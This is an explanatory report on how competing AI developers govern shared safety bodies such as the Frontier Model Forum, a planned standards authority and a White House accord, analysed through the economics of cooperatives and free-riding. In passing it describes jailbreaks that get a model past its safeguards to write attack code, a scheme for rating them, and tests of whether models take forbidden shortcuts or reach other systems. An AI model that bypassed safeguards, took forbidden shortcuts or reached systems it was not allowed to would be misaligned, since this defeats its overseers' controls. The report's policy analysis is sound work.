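# Governance failures in shared safety bodies run by competing AI developers

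## Which shared safety bodies do AI developers have, and what do they do?

A shared safety body is an organisation that several competing AI developers fund or govern together for safety work. Its members may use it to pay for research, warn one another about attacks and malfunctions, write common standards, or have their models tested. Economists have repeatedly found the same problems in similar organisations in older industries, such as farm cooperatives, research consortia and mutual insurers. Members contribute too little when others will pay, and they undervalue work whose benefits will come after they expect to leave. They also want different things from the shared programme, lose control of the people who run the organisation, and spend money trying to influence its decisions. How much these problems will affect AI safety bodies depends a good deal on what the bodies do and what powers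 they have. As of December 2026, there are few such bodies, and they have very little power.

### Who and what these bodies deal with

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. When the Australian Government announced in November 2026 that it would regulate frontier developers, it described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman. Under a definition like this, a model may stop qualifying within months as the technology improves, so any body for frontier developers has to review regularly which companies count.

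A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give the model a copy of some real software and see whether it can break in, or set it a task with a forbidden shortcut and see whether it takes the shortcut. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that developers run their own evaluations, have people attack their models to find weaknesses, and publish the results. This makes developers the main assessors of their own technology. In an audit, as the term is used here, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work, such as whether the monitoring system raises an alarm when it should. The auditor may never test the model's abilities.

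A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator. AI developers cite the example of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is private, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. US law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion effectively puts a brokerage out of business. People who propose "a FINRA for AI" can easily overlook this legal backing.

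### Sharing information, writing standards, testing models

Shared safety bodies do three fairly different jobs, which require different things of members. For example, suppose a researcher at one developer finds a jailbreak, a repeatable way of getting round a model's safeguards. This one gets the model to write working attack code, and the researcher suspects that rival models have the same flaw.

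A body that shares information passes one member's warning about a flaw to the other members. This takes little effort, but the company that found the flaw has to admit to it in front of competitors, while everyone else benefits.

A standards body writes a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, or a rule on how quickly developers should fix them. Members don't have to hand over their models, but they do have to agree on a text, and a deadline that suits a company with a large security team may be hard for a smaller company to meet.

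A pooled evaluation body is a shared safety body that tests its members' models or arranges for others to do so. For example, it tries a jailbreak on each member's system and records which systems fail. It needs access to models before their release, a lot of computing power, and staff who could earn very high pay at the companies they examine. Its findings can delay a product.

One organisation can do all three jobs, but it needs much stronger powers for testing than for sharing. If a member ignores a warning, the harm falls mostly on that member and its users, but the organisation cannot test a member that refuses unless somebody can make that member comply.

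### The Frontier Model Forum

The main shared safety body in operation is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its member companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In organisational economics it is a consortium, meaning an organisation through which firms carry out a joint project while remaining separate.

In its founding announcement, the Frontier Model Forum said it would have an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy. The founding companies would set up the charter, funding and executive board, and they promised to consult governments and civil society. An operating board of representatives from the member companies now governs the Forum, so outsiders can advise, but the companies affected by its standards make the decisions.

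The Forum states that it does not lobby, but its members can and do lobby on their own account. The Forum's work and its members' lobbying also involve similar staff. When the Forum published its latest standard, executives from five companies supplied supporting statements, and three of the five hold posts in policy or public affairs.

The Forum has a grant fund for outside research, an arrangement for exchanging information about threats, and workstreams, which are continuing programmes that each cover one area of risk. One workstream deals with AI-enabled cyberattacks and another with security. The latest product of this work, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, presents a first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. Without a common scale, two organisations may judge the same jailbreak differently, and a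 security team may spend its time on a harmless one while a dangerous one waits. The framework combines scores in four categories into a tier. Two of the categories, capability gain and capability scope, concern what the jailbreak unlocks. The other two, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, concern how readily people can find and use it.

Security experts from the member companies wrote the framework, as Anthropic's head of public affairs acknowledged in her statement. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them in consultation with its members, so the members both draft the standard and have a say in which objections count. This may well be the right arrangement for a rating scale, since few outsiders have seen as many jailbreaks as the security teams of large AI developers. It would look much worse if a high rating obliged a company to withdraw a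 model, but the Forum has attached no such duty. The Forum presents the framework as an aid to setting priorities and says it will keep checking whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It does not claim to be using the scale to test its members' models.

The five companies that endorsed the framework are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not among them, but this alone does not show that it has left the Forum.

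### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their developers released them to the public. It could be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In either case, he wanted the United States to back it. He wrote that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. The Straits Times quoted that passage in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) and reported that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that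 it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Nine days later the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies were going ahead "on their own, without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved, according to 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

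Without the federal agency and the legal duty to belong, the FINRA model is just a private association that can write rules and, at most, expel a member. Nobody has said what enforcement powers SAFA would have, as Stan also notes.

The functions under discussion are clearer. In 李's account, SAFA would do the following:

- support testing by third parties before a developer deploys a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
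- spell out what each laboratory must do to honour the voluntary safety promises that it has already made;
- accredit independent audit firms and individual auditors.

Most of this is the work of a standards body. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should also run tests itself, which would make it a full pooled evaluation body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for the tests that newer models require and wanted to add more testing. It was still undecided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

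The membership was open too. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or the many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and SAFA itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. It is hard to see how this would work on a company that never joined, since a private body cannot force it to comply. Meta's chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel.

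People mentioned in September as possible leaders of SAFA included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. ETV Bharat reported that the companies were already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 cautioned that the group had not formally contacted everyone on its list. For scientific adviser, the group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Those two posts would tie Christiano to one of the developers and to the government office whose work SAFA might duplicate.

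None of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch by early December 2026. The White House met all three on 3 December, and its statement, as Reuters summarised it, gives a date for hiring external auditors but does not mention SAFA, which was supposed to accredit them. The omission is weak evidence that SAFA has not launched, since the meeting was about something else. Still, it is safest to describe SAFA as a plan with a working group, a list of possible leaders and a target date that has nearly arrived.

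### The White House accord

Five days after the news of SAFA, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (The administration prefers the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.) MercoPress's *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is xAI. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to...* (2026).

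*Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, describes the accord's four layers of control. First, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after deployment. The areas of concern are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to other computer systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check the same things. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive both sets of reports and make sure someone acts on them.

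Under the accord's four layers, each company monitors itself and hires an outsider to monitor it as well. No company has the right to inspect another's models, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) recorded in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The only shared element is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Strictly speaking, then, the accord creates no shared safety body, though those meetings could grow into one. The Center for AI Safety, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, found little in the four layers that went beyond what frontier developers had already promised. It thought the meetings might be the most important part, because they could give rivals some protection under antitrust law.

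The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. As Mondaq's commentary shows, it also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, what methods an auditor should use and whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The accord does raise the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time".

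The administration added little to this for two months. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). That is quite different from supervising safety. The task force met the signatories on 3 December, the date given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House list of participants names SpaceX instead of xAI.

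The meeting produced dates. As Reuters reported them from the White House statement, they are:

| Date | What the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways |
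| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The companies are due to pick auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls being audited are due, so for the first weeks an auditor may have little to audit against. The deadline for picking auditors also falls at or before the hoped-for launch of SAFA, so if all six companies meet it, they will have chosen their auditors before there is an industry body to accredit any. It is also unclear from the phrase "minimum internal standards" whether the six will share one set of standards or each write their own.

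*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the December date as a deadline that the task force set for the developers. "Deadline" is a strong word, because the White House has announced no consequence for missing it. A company that hires nobody by December 31 breaks a public promise to the president. In the politics of 2026 that may have consequences, but the president would decide what they are.

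### Pledges and planned laws around these bodies

The memberships only partly overlap, so no single arrangement covers every developer, and each can choose the promises that suit it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum, make up the SAFA working group and signed the accord. Microsoft helped to found the Forum and Amazon endorsed its latest framework, but neither signed the accord. Meta signed the accord but is not part of SAFA. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and the French developer Mistral, and six governments signed a further pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Google and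 Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how the pledge would be enforced.

The proposals to compel AI developers all rely on governments. The Australian plan includes a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not yet published draft legislation. In the United States, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills before Congress, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also require official approval before each release of an advanced model, which they think would only formalise how the administration already operates. If they are right, the strongest check on a release in December 2026 is informal pressure from the White House, applied outside all the bodies in the table below.

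| Body | Who pays | Who governs | What it can compel | What happens to a member that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (founded 2023) | Member companies | An operating board of member representatives | Nothing under its jailbreak framework, which is guidance | No announced penalty |
| SAFA (planned; no confirmed launch by early December 2026) | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Undecided; the working group comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided; with no law behind it, probably loss of membership at most |
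| White House accord (signed September 2026; a set of commitments without an organisation) | Each company, for its own team and auditor | Each company's own board committee; the Super Intelligence Force discusses progress with the signatories | Nothing | No penalty in the text; possible displeasure at the White House |

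## What can go wrong in an organisation owned by its users?

The companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum also govern it and use what it produces. Farmers have run dairies and grain stores in much the same way for over a century.

### What an owner has

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. Economists call the right to the earnings a residual claim, because it covers only what remains after the firm has paid its workers, lenders and suppliers. No contract covers every situation, so somebody must also hold the residual control rights, which are the right to decide whatever contracts and rules leave open. Hansmann counts a shareholder in a large company as an owner even if she uses her control rights only to vote for a board occasionally.

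The right to control a firm and the right to its surplus usually go together, because people who have control but receive none of the surplus have little reason to make it large. In *Ownership, Governance and Related Trade-Offs in Agricultural Cooperatives*, Iliopoulos (2014) adds that people who bear only part of the cost of a decision tend to ignore the rest.

Suppose 100 dairy farms own a cheese plant as a cooperative. (The figures in this example are invented.) Each farm delivers a million litres of milk a year. After paying the farms the local price for their milk, and paying its staff and its bank, the plant has $2 million left. It shares this out at 2 cents a litre, so each farm gets $20,000. Each farm also has one vote when the members elect the board. A farmer who retires has to leave the cooperative, and she gets back only what she originally put in, even if the plant has gained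 value since. Iliopoulos calls an organisation with rules like these a traditional cooperative.

Other organisations allocate the two rights differently:

| Form | Who takes the surplus | Who holds residual control | Can an owner sell her stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder company | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Shareholders, through a board | Yes, if she can find a buyer |
| Traditional cooperative | Members, in proportion to use | Members, with equal votes or votes in proportion to use | No |
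| Mutual insurer | Policyholders | Policyholders, through a board | No |
| Consortium | Whoever the members' agreement names, if there is a surplus | Member firms, usually through a joint board | Depends on the agreement |
| Non-profit | Nobody; the organisation must spend it on its work | Its board, which may consist of members' representatives | No |

The categories overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is both a consortium and a non-profit. Hansmann describes the shareholder company as a kind of cooperative, whose members supply capital as the members of a dairy cooperative supply milk. User ownership is also not unusual. When Hansmann published his book on the subject in 1996, mutuals sold half of all life insurance in the United States, according to the website For Work / Against Work.

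### Why farmers would own a dairy

Milk spoils within days, so if a valley has only one dairy, its owner can wait until the farmers' tanks are full and then offer a lower price. The farmers must accept it or pour the milk away. Economists call this a hold-up. Farmers who own the dairy avoid this risk, but they have to supervise its managers, settle disagreements among themselves and bear the losses in a bad year.

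Hansmann's book, *The Ownership of Enterprise*, gives a rule for weighing these costs. Hansmann calls all the groups that deal with a firm its patrons. The dairy's patrons include the farmers who sell it milk, the investors who supply its capital and the shops that buy its cheese. Any of these groups could own the firm, which would then deal with the others by contract. Ownership tends to fall to the group for which the combined costs of owning and contracting are lowest. In symbols, let O<sub>j</sub> be the cost of ownership when group j owns the firm, and C<sub>ij</sub> the cost of contracting with group i when group j owns it. With n groups, the efficient owner is the group j with the smallest O<sub>j</sub> + C<sub>1j</sub> + C<sub>2j</sub> + … + C<sub>nj</sub>.

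Here are invented annual costs for the dairy, in millions of dollars. For simplicity, contracting with the owners themselves costs nothing.

| Owners | Cost of ownership | Contracting with farmers | Contracting with investors | Contracting with shops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Investors | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Shops | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The farmers are the most expensive owners here, but they should still own the dairy because exposing them to hold-ups by another owner would cost even more. Suppose a rival dairy opens nearby. Farmers can now take their milk elsewhere, so the cost of contracting with them drops from 6 to 3. The total cost is then 5 under investor ownership, 7 under shop ownership and still 6 under farmer ownership. Investors have become the efficient owners, even though the cooperative runs as well as before.

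Hansmann gives real cases of this. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers couldn't tell what was in a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them, so farmers set up supply cooperatives. After federal disclosure rules helped make quality easier to check, investor-owned firms won the market back. Brokers used to own stock exchanges collectively, but the exchanges began turning into investor-owned companies as they faced competition from new ways of trading.

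The rule predicts which form of ownership will occur in practice only where ownership can change hands fairly easily and neither law nor taxation strongly favours one form. Hansmann gives more weight to collective decisions than to any other cost of ownership. Cooperatives that market crops typically handle just one, although handling several would spread their risks, and he takes this as a sign of how much trouble members with different interests cause one another. Some leading law firms once divided their profits strictly by partners' ages, which left partners little to argue about but gave them no financial reason to work harder.

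### Cook's five problems

The farmers' $3 million cost of ownership comes from several problems. The economist Michael Cook distinguished five in a 1995 paper on the future of American farm cooperatives. Royer's *Cooperative Organizational Strategies* traces three of them, the horizon, portfolio and control problems, to a 1979 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on worker-managed firms. Vitaliano, Porter and Scully, and others applied this work on property rights to cooperatives in the 1980s. All three problems arise because a member cannot sell her claim on the future surplus.

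Both outsiders and members can free-ride on a cooperative. A farm that never joined may sell its milk to a rival dairy that now has to match the cooperative's price, and so gain from a plant it did not pay for. New members can free-ride too. Suppose 25 more farms join for a token fee when the plant is already full. Their milk adds nothing to the $2 million surplus, but they receive the same payment per litre as everyone else, so each founder's share falls from $20,000 to $16,000. Founders who expect this will hesitate to pay for another plant.

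Suppose next that a brand campaign costs each farm $10,000 today and brings it $2,000 a year for twenty years. Ignoring interest, a young farmer gets back $40,000, while one who retires in three years gets back $6,000 and will sensibly vote against it. If the retiring farmer owned shares that she could sell, a buyer would pay her something for the remaining seventeen years of returns. Royer expects this "horizon problem" to affect research, marketing and other intangible investments most.

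In a dairy cooperative, a farmer's stake depends on how much milk she delivers, regardless of how much risk she wants to take. If people start eating less cheese, her farm and the cooperative may both lose money, and she cannot sell part of her stake to buy something safer. Such members push the whole cooperative towards cautious investments, even when they expect a riskier one to pay better. Economists call this the portfolio problem, because all members have to share the same set of investments.

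The control problem is that managers may prefer, say, a grander headquarters to a better milk price. Members of a cooperative have no share price by which to judge how the plant is doing, and they cannot reward good managers with shares. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Hansmann thinks farmers make good supervisors because they deal with the dairy all the time and depend on it for their income. Iliopoulos reports that others think farmers lack the necessary knowledge and that each leaves the supervising to the rest.

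Influence costs are the time and money members spend lobbying the board, together with the harm from any bad decision that results. If a cooperative's board plans a second plant, for example, every farmer wants it nearby to save on transport, so members lobby the board and the plant may end up in the wrong place. Cook took the concept from the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Royer notes that Cook did not explain why cooperatives should suffer more from influence costs than other firms, and suggests it is because shareholders all want more money, while farmers want different things depending on what and where they farm.

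### The life cycle of a cooperative

Cook fitted the five problems into a five-stage life cycle. In the first stage, as Royer summarises it, farmers set up a cooperative because a glut has pushed prices down or because a powerful buyer or supplier is exploiting them. In the second, cooperatives that set out to cure a glut usually fail, since they can do little about it, while those that stand up to a powerful buyer or supplier usually survive. The survivors' success leads competitors to improve their prices in the third stage, so members gain less from belonging and start to notice its drawbacks. The invented rival dairy had the same effect. In the fourth stage, the leaders weigh these drawbacks against what members would lose if the cooperative closed, and in the fifth they choose what to do.

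They have three options:

- Exit, by closing down or by turning into an investor-owned company. Weak cooperatives tend to close or merge, and strong ones to convert.
- Continue, either by raising outside money through subsidiaries and joint ventures or by making members' capital and votes proportional to their use.
- Make what Cook called a transition to a "new generation" cooperative, in which members buy tradable rights to deliver their crops.

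About 1,100 wheat farmers owned Dakota Growers Pasta in the late 1990s and held tradable rights to deliver wheat to it. Cook and Iliopoulos (1999) report in *Beginning to Inform the Theory of the Cooperative Firm* that the right to deliver a bushel originally cost $3.89 and later sold for between $7.50 and $11.50. A retiring member could therefore sell her rights and collect some of the value of future years, which largely removes the horizon problem. However, she could sell only to another eligible farmer and needed the board's consent.

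The life cycle may explain why American farm cooperatives lost ground in the 1980s. Their share of farmers' sales fell from 30% in 1982 to about 25% a few years later, by which time members were complaining of "too much politics" and slow decisions. Cook and Iliopoulos think members had begun to notice these problems because rivals now offered similar prices. They may be right, but a farm depression struck in 1983 and would have made members unhappy with their cooperatives anyway.

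Irish dairies offer a closer test. In 1992 Jacobson studied fifteen dairy cooperatives. Seven had recently adopted some kind of corporate structure or sold out to corporations, and eight had done neither. Leaders of the seven said they needed outside capital to grow. Harte, who has his own life-cycle theory, doubted this in most cases, because the cooperatives had little debt and more than enough cash to maintain their plants. The other eight cared more about paying farmers a high price for their milk than about growing. The leaders' goals thus seem to have had a lot to do with which cooperatives converted. The US Department of Agriculture's *Cooperative Conversion and Restructuring In Theory and Practice* also finds the standard economic explanations of conversion inadequate, and proposes a sociological theory that includes the tension between democracy and economy.

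Studies of efficiency don't settle the matter either. Porter and Scully compared milk processors in 1987, found the cooperatives less efficient and blamed their property rights. Sexton and Iskow later pointed out that cooperatives often serve regions with few farms, where a small plant reduces transport costs. Porter and Scully had left out those costs, so plants that were small for good reason looked inefficient. Royer reviews this dispute and several other studies and judges the evidence far from conclusive.

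Many cooperatives have also lasted a long time. *Cooperative longevity* (Iliopoulos and Valentinov, 2018) reports that 134 agricultural cooperatives in the United States celebrated their hundredth anniversary in 2014. Iliopoulos and Valentinov criticise researchers for concentrating on cooperatives' internal problems and neglecting their success. The count of 134 leaves out cooperatives that failed, so it is not a survival rate, but it makes it hard to believe that the five problems are always fatal.

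### What carries over to AI safety

Members of a shared safety body contribute money, staff, computing power, information about attacks and access to their models. In return they get safer technology, a better reputation and influence over the rules. They are therefore both its suppliers and its customers, much like the dairy farmers.

Hansmann's rule suggests why developers might want to own a shared safety body. A developer that sends an unreleased model to a commercial testing firm has to worry about leaks and may struggle to judge the quality of the tests. Owning the testing body jointly could reduce both worries, but developers would have to agree with their rivals on how to run it. Joint ownership should be easier for a body that only circulates warnings, because its owners have less to agree on.

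Cook's problems also have fairly obvious counterparts in a shared safety body. A developer can let its rivals pay for the research, or reject a ten-year programme because the developer may no longer be at the frontier when it ends. It may dislike a programme that suits companies with other products. It may also find that the body's staff have aims of their own, or lobby for a test that its own models pass.

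Farm cooperatives grade their members' crops, much as a shared safety body might evaluate its members' models. When Balbach studied the American beet sugar industry in 1998, growers owned only three of its nine companies, and only those three paid according to how much sugar they could extract from the beets. Royer suggests that the growers presumably trusted measurements from a plant they owned. Iliopoulos and Cook, in *The Internal Organization of the Cooperative Firm*, find this too general, because members of large cooperatives with several crops quarrel over grades so much that boards routinely hire an outside company to do the grading. Frontier developers would probably resemble the members of these large cooperatives, since they sell different products and a bad evaluation could delay a release.

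Hansmann observes that local shop owners often jointly own the central company of a hardware chain, but that this arrangement is rare in fast food. He suggests the likely reason is that a fast-food chain must be ready to expel a restaurant that damages the brand, and co-owners find it hard to expel one another. Developers that share a safety body face the same difficulty when one of them fails a safety test.

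### Where the comparison weakens

A dairy cooperative has a surplus to share among its members, but a shared safety body usually doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, so it cannot distribute earnings to the companies that control it. By Hansmann's definition it has no owners, because its members have control but no claim on residual earnings. They benefit through their own businesses, for example when a jailbreak does no damage or a regulator stays calm, and they receive no annual payment from which to judge whether the body did well.

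Hansmann explains why the non-profit form is useful when people cannot check what they are paying for. Donors to famine relief rarely see the food arrive, and they can trust a charity more if its managers are barred from keeping any surplus. That restriction works less well for an organisation that tests its own members, because they make their money elsewhere and could gain far more from an easy test than from any surplus they might take out of the testing body.

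Like a traditional cooperative, a safety body has no saleable shares. Cooperatives can address this problem. Dakota Growers, for example, could put a price on the right to deliver a bushel of wheat. Safety research has no obvious equivalent unit, and the other members would be unlikely to let a departing developer sell its seat to the highest bidder. Cook's transition is therefore mostly unavailable to a safety body.

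The most important difference is who benefits. If the dairy makes bad cheese, its members lose money and find out quickly. If a pooled evaluation body passes a dangerous model, the harm may fall mainly on people who have no dealings with the body. Hansmann's rule counts only the costs to a firm's patrons, so it leaves these people out. An arrangement could therefore minimise costs for every developer involved, and leave them with no complaints, but still serve the public poorly.

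The Forum's survival would not prove much either. Hansmann warns that longevity is weaker evidence of efficiency for a non-profit than for a firm with owners, because nobody stands to gain by selling or closing a mediocre non-profit. The Forum depends on its members' support, so its survival suggests that they find it worth the money, but they may value its effect on their reputations more than its effect on safety.

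### Surplus or control?

Economists often describe Cook's list as problems of "vaguely defined property rights". The members' rights are vague in that a retiring farmer has some claim on the cheese plant, but no price for it and no buyer. Iliopoulos and Cook also use the phrase, and they reject Royer's view that Cook's life cycle inevitably ends in dissolution or conversion. They argue that clearer rights can keep a cooperative going.

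They also identify a disagreement about what ownership is. The work on the five problems follows an older tradition that equates ownership with the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. The incomplete-contracts approach, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart introduced in 1986, equates it with residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. Hart and John Moore have since applied this approach to cooperatives.

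Grossman and Hart consider two parties who each make an investment that no contract can specify. They later bargain over how to use what they have built. If they cannot agree, whoever holds residual control decides, so that party expects a better bargain and has more reason to invest. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose investment adds most to the joint gain.

This approach may suit a shared safety body better than the older one, since such a body has decisions to make but no surplus to divide. Suppose evaluators spend six months building tests for one developer's models, and the charter does not mention access to the next model. If the developers hold residual control, they can refuse access. Evaluators who expect a refusal will put less work into their tests, which is an argument for giving them, or some third party, the final say over access. But developers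 also have to build secure ways of letting outsiders in and explain weaknesses they would rather keep quiet, and they will do less of both if evaluators can publish whatever they like. Grossman and Hart's rule would give control to whichever side's effort matters more for finding dangerous flaws, and that may well be a different side for access than for publication.

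## Why would a developer let its rivals pay for safety work?

A developer that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit. If it funds a better test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the researchers publish the test, every rival can use it for free. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. This is the free-rider problem, one of five problems Cook identified in farm cooperatives.

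The simplest way for a developer to free-ride is to stay out of the shared body. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Similarly, a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum can read the guidance the Forum publishes, and it gains if the members' work prevents an accident that would have turned the public against AI.

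A developer can also join and pay its dues but do little else, sending nobody senior to the meetings and keeping its most useful findings to itself. A dues formula can set how much money each member owes, but it can't set how much effort the member's security team puts in.

A developer may also join to improve its reputation without changing its practices. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes how a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". Companies acting alone respond to public pressure in different ways, so outsiders can learn something about each company from its response. Once they have all signed the same code, they look alike. Membership also offers some protection after an accident, because a company can argue that it was following accepted practice.

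Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses free-riding alongside adverse selection, where companies with poor records are keen to join because membership hides those records, and moral hazard, where members make less effort when nobody checks. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, if governments and customers reward membership, fewer companies will stay outside, but more of those that join will do so only for the reward.

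### Five developers and a unit of safety work

In an invented example, five developers can each provide one unit of safety work, such as a published test. A unit costs its provider $1 million and gives every developer, including the provider, a benefit worth $400,000.

A developer that provides a unit alone pays 1 and gets 0.4 back, so it loses 0.6. It has no commercial reason to do this, even though the unit is worth 2 to the five developers together. If all five provide a unit, each pays 1 and receives 5 × 0.4 = 2, for a gain of 1.

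| Developers that contribute | Net gain of each contributor | Gain of each outsider | Net gain of all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 5 |

Suppose three developers agree to contribute as long as the agreement benefits them. Each gains 0.2. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.2 by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gets nothing instead of 0.2. Because each developer does better by staying, the coalition of three is self-enforcing, meaning that it holds together without a court or a regulator.

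A fourth developer outside the agreement already gains 1.2. If it joined, the total would rise to four units but its own gain would fall to 0.6, so it stays out. An agreement among four or all five would collapse for the same reason. A member that leaves an agreement of five raises its gain from 1 to 1.6, because the other four remain, and one that leaves an agreement of four raises its gain from 0.6 to 1.2. A member loses by leaving only when the agreement has three members.

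Together, the five developers gain 3 units, which is much better than none but 2 fewer than the 5 they could have gained. The coalition members also do worse than the outsiders by exactly the cost of the work. Every developer wants a coalition of three to exist but would prefer not to be in it, so they may all wait for somebody else to start one.

The same numbers can illustrate the other forms of free-riding. If one of the three members secretly does no work, it gets 0.8 from the other two units instead of 0.2, and the two honest members each end up with a net loss of 0.2. They would stop working if they knew. If membership alone improves a company's reputation by an amount worth 0.3, a fourth company that joins in name only gets 1.5, more than it would get as an honest outsider.

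### Olson, Barrett and the assumptions

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As King and Lenox summarise him, a large group needs sanctions to overcome free-riding. In a small group, one or a few members may value the shared benefit enough to bear more than their share of the cost.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that can last without a world government to enforce them, because no signatory gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The coalition of three is a simple example. Barrett concluded that such a treaty can attract many signatories only when they gain little by cooperating.

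The self-enforcing coalition is the smallest one whose members gain by contributing. If each unit gives every developer a benefit of b, the coalition needs at least 1/b members, rounded up to a whole number. For the five developers with b at 0.4, 1/b is 2.5, so the coalition has three members. If b falls to 0.21, all five must contribute for contributing to be worthwhile, so all five will, but each gains only 0.05. If b rises to 0.6, two members are enough and the other three free-ride. Adding more developers does not enlarge the coalition. With ten developers and b at 0.4, it has three members and seven outsiders.

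The result depends heavily on what the remaining members do when one leaves. The third member stays because it believes the other two would stop if it left. If they would carry on, because they have already hired staff and signed contracts or would be ashamed to give up, the third member can leave and collect 0.8. So a coalition whose members are sincerely committed to safety may be easier to exploit than one whose members are ready to quit.

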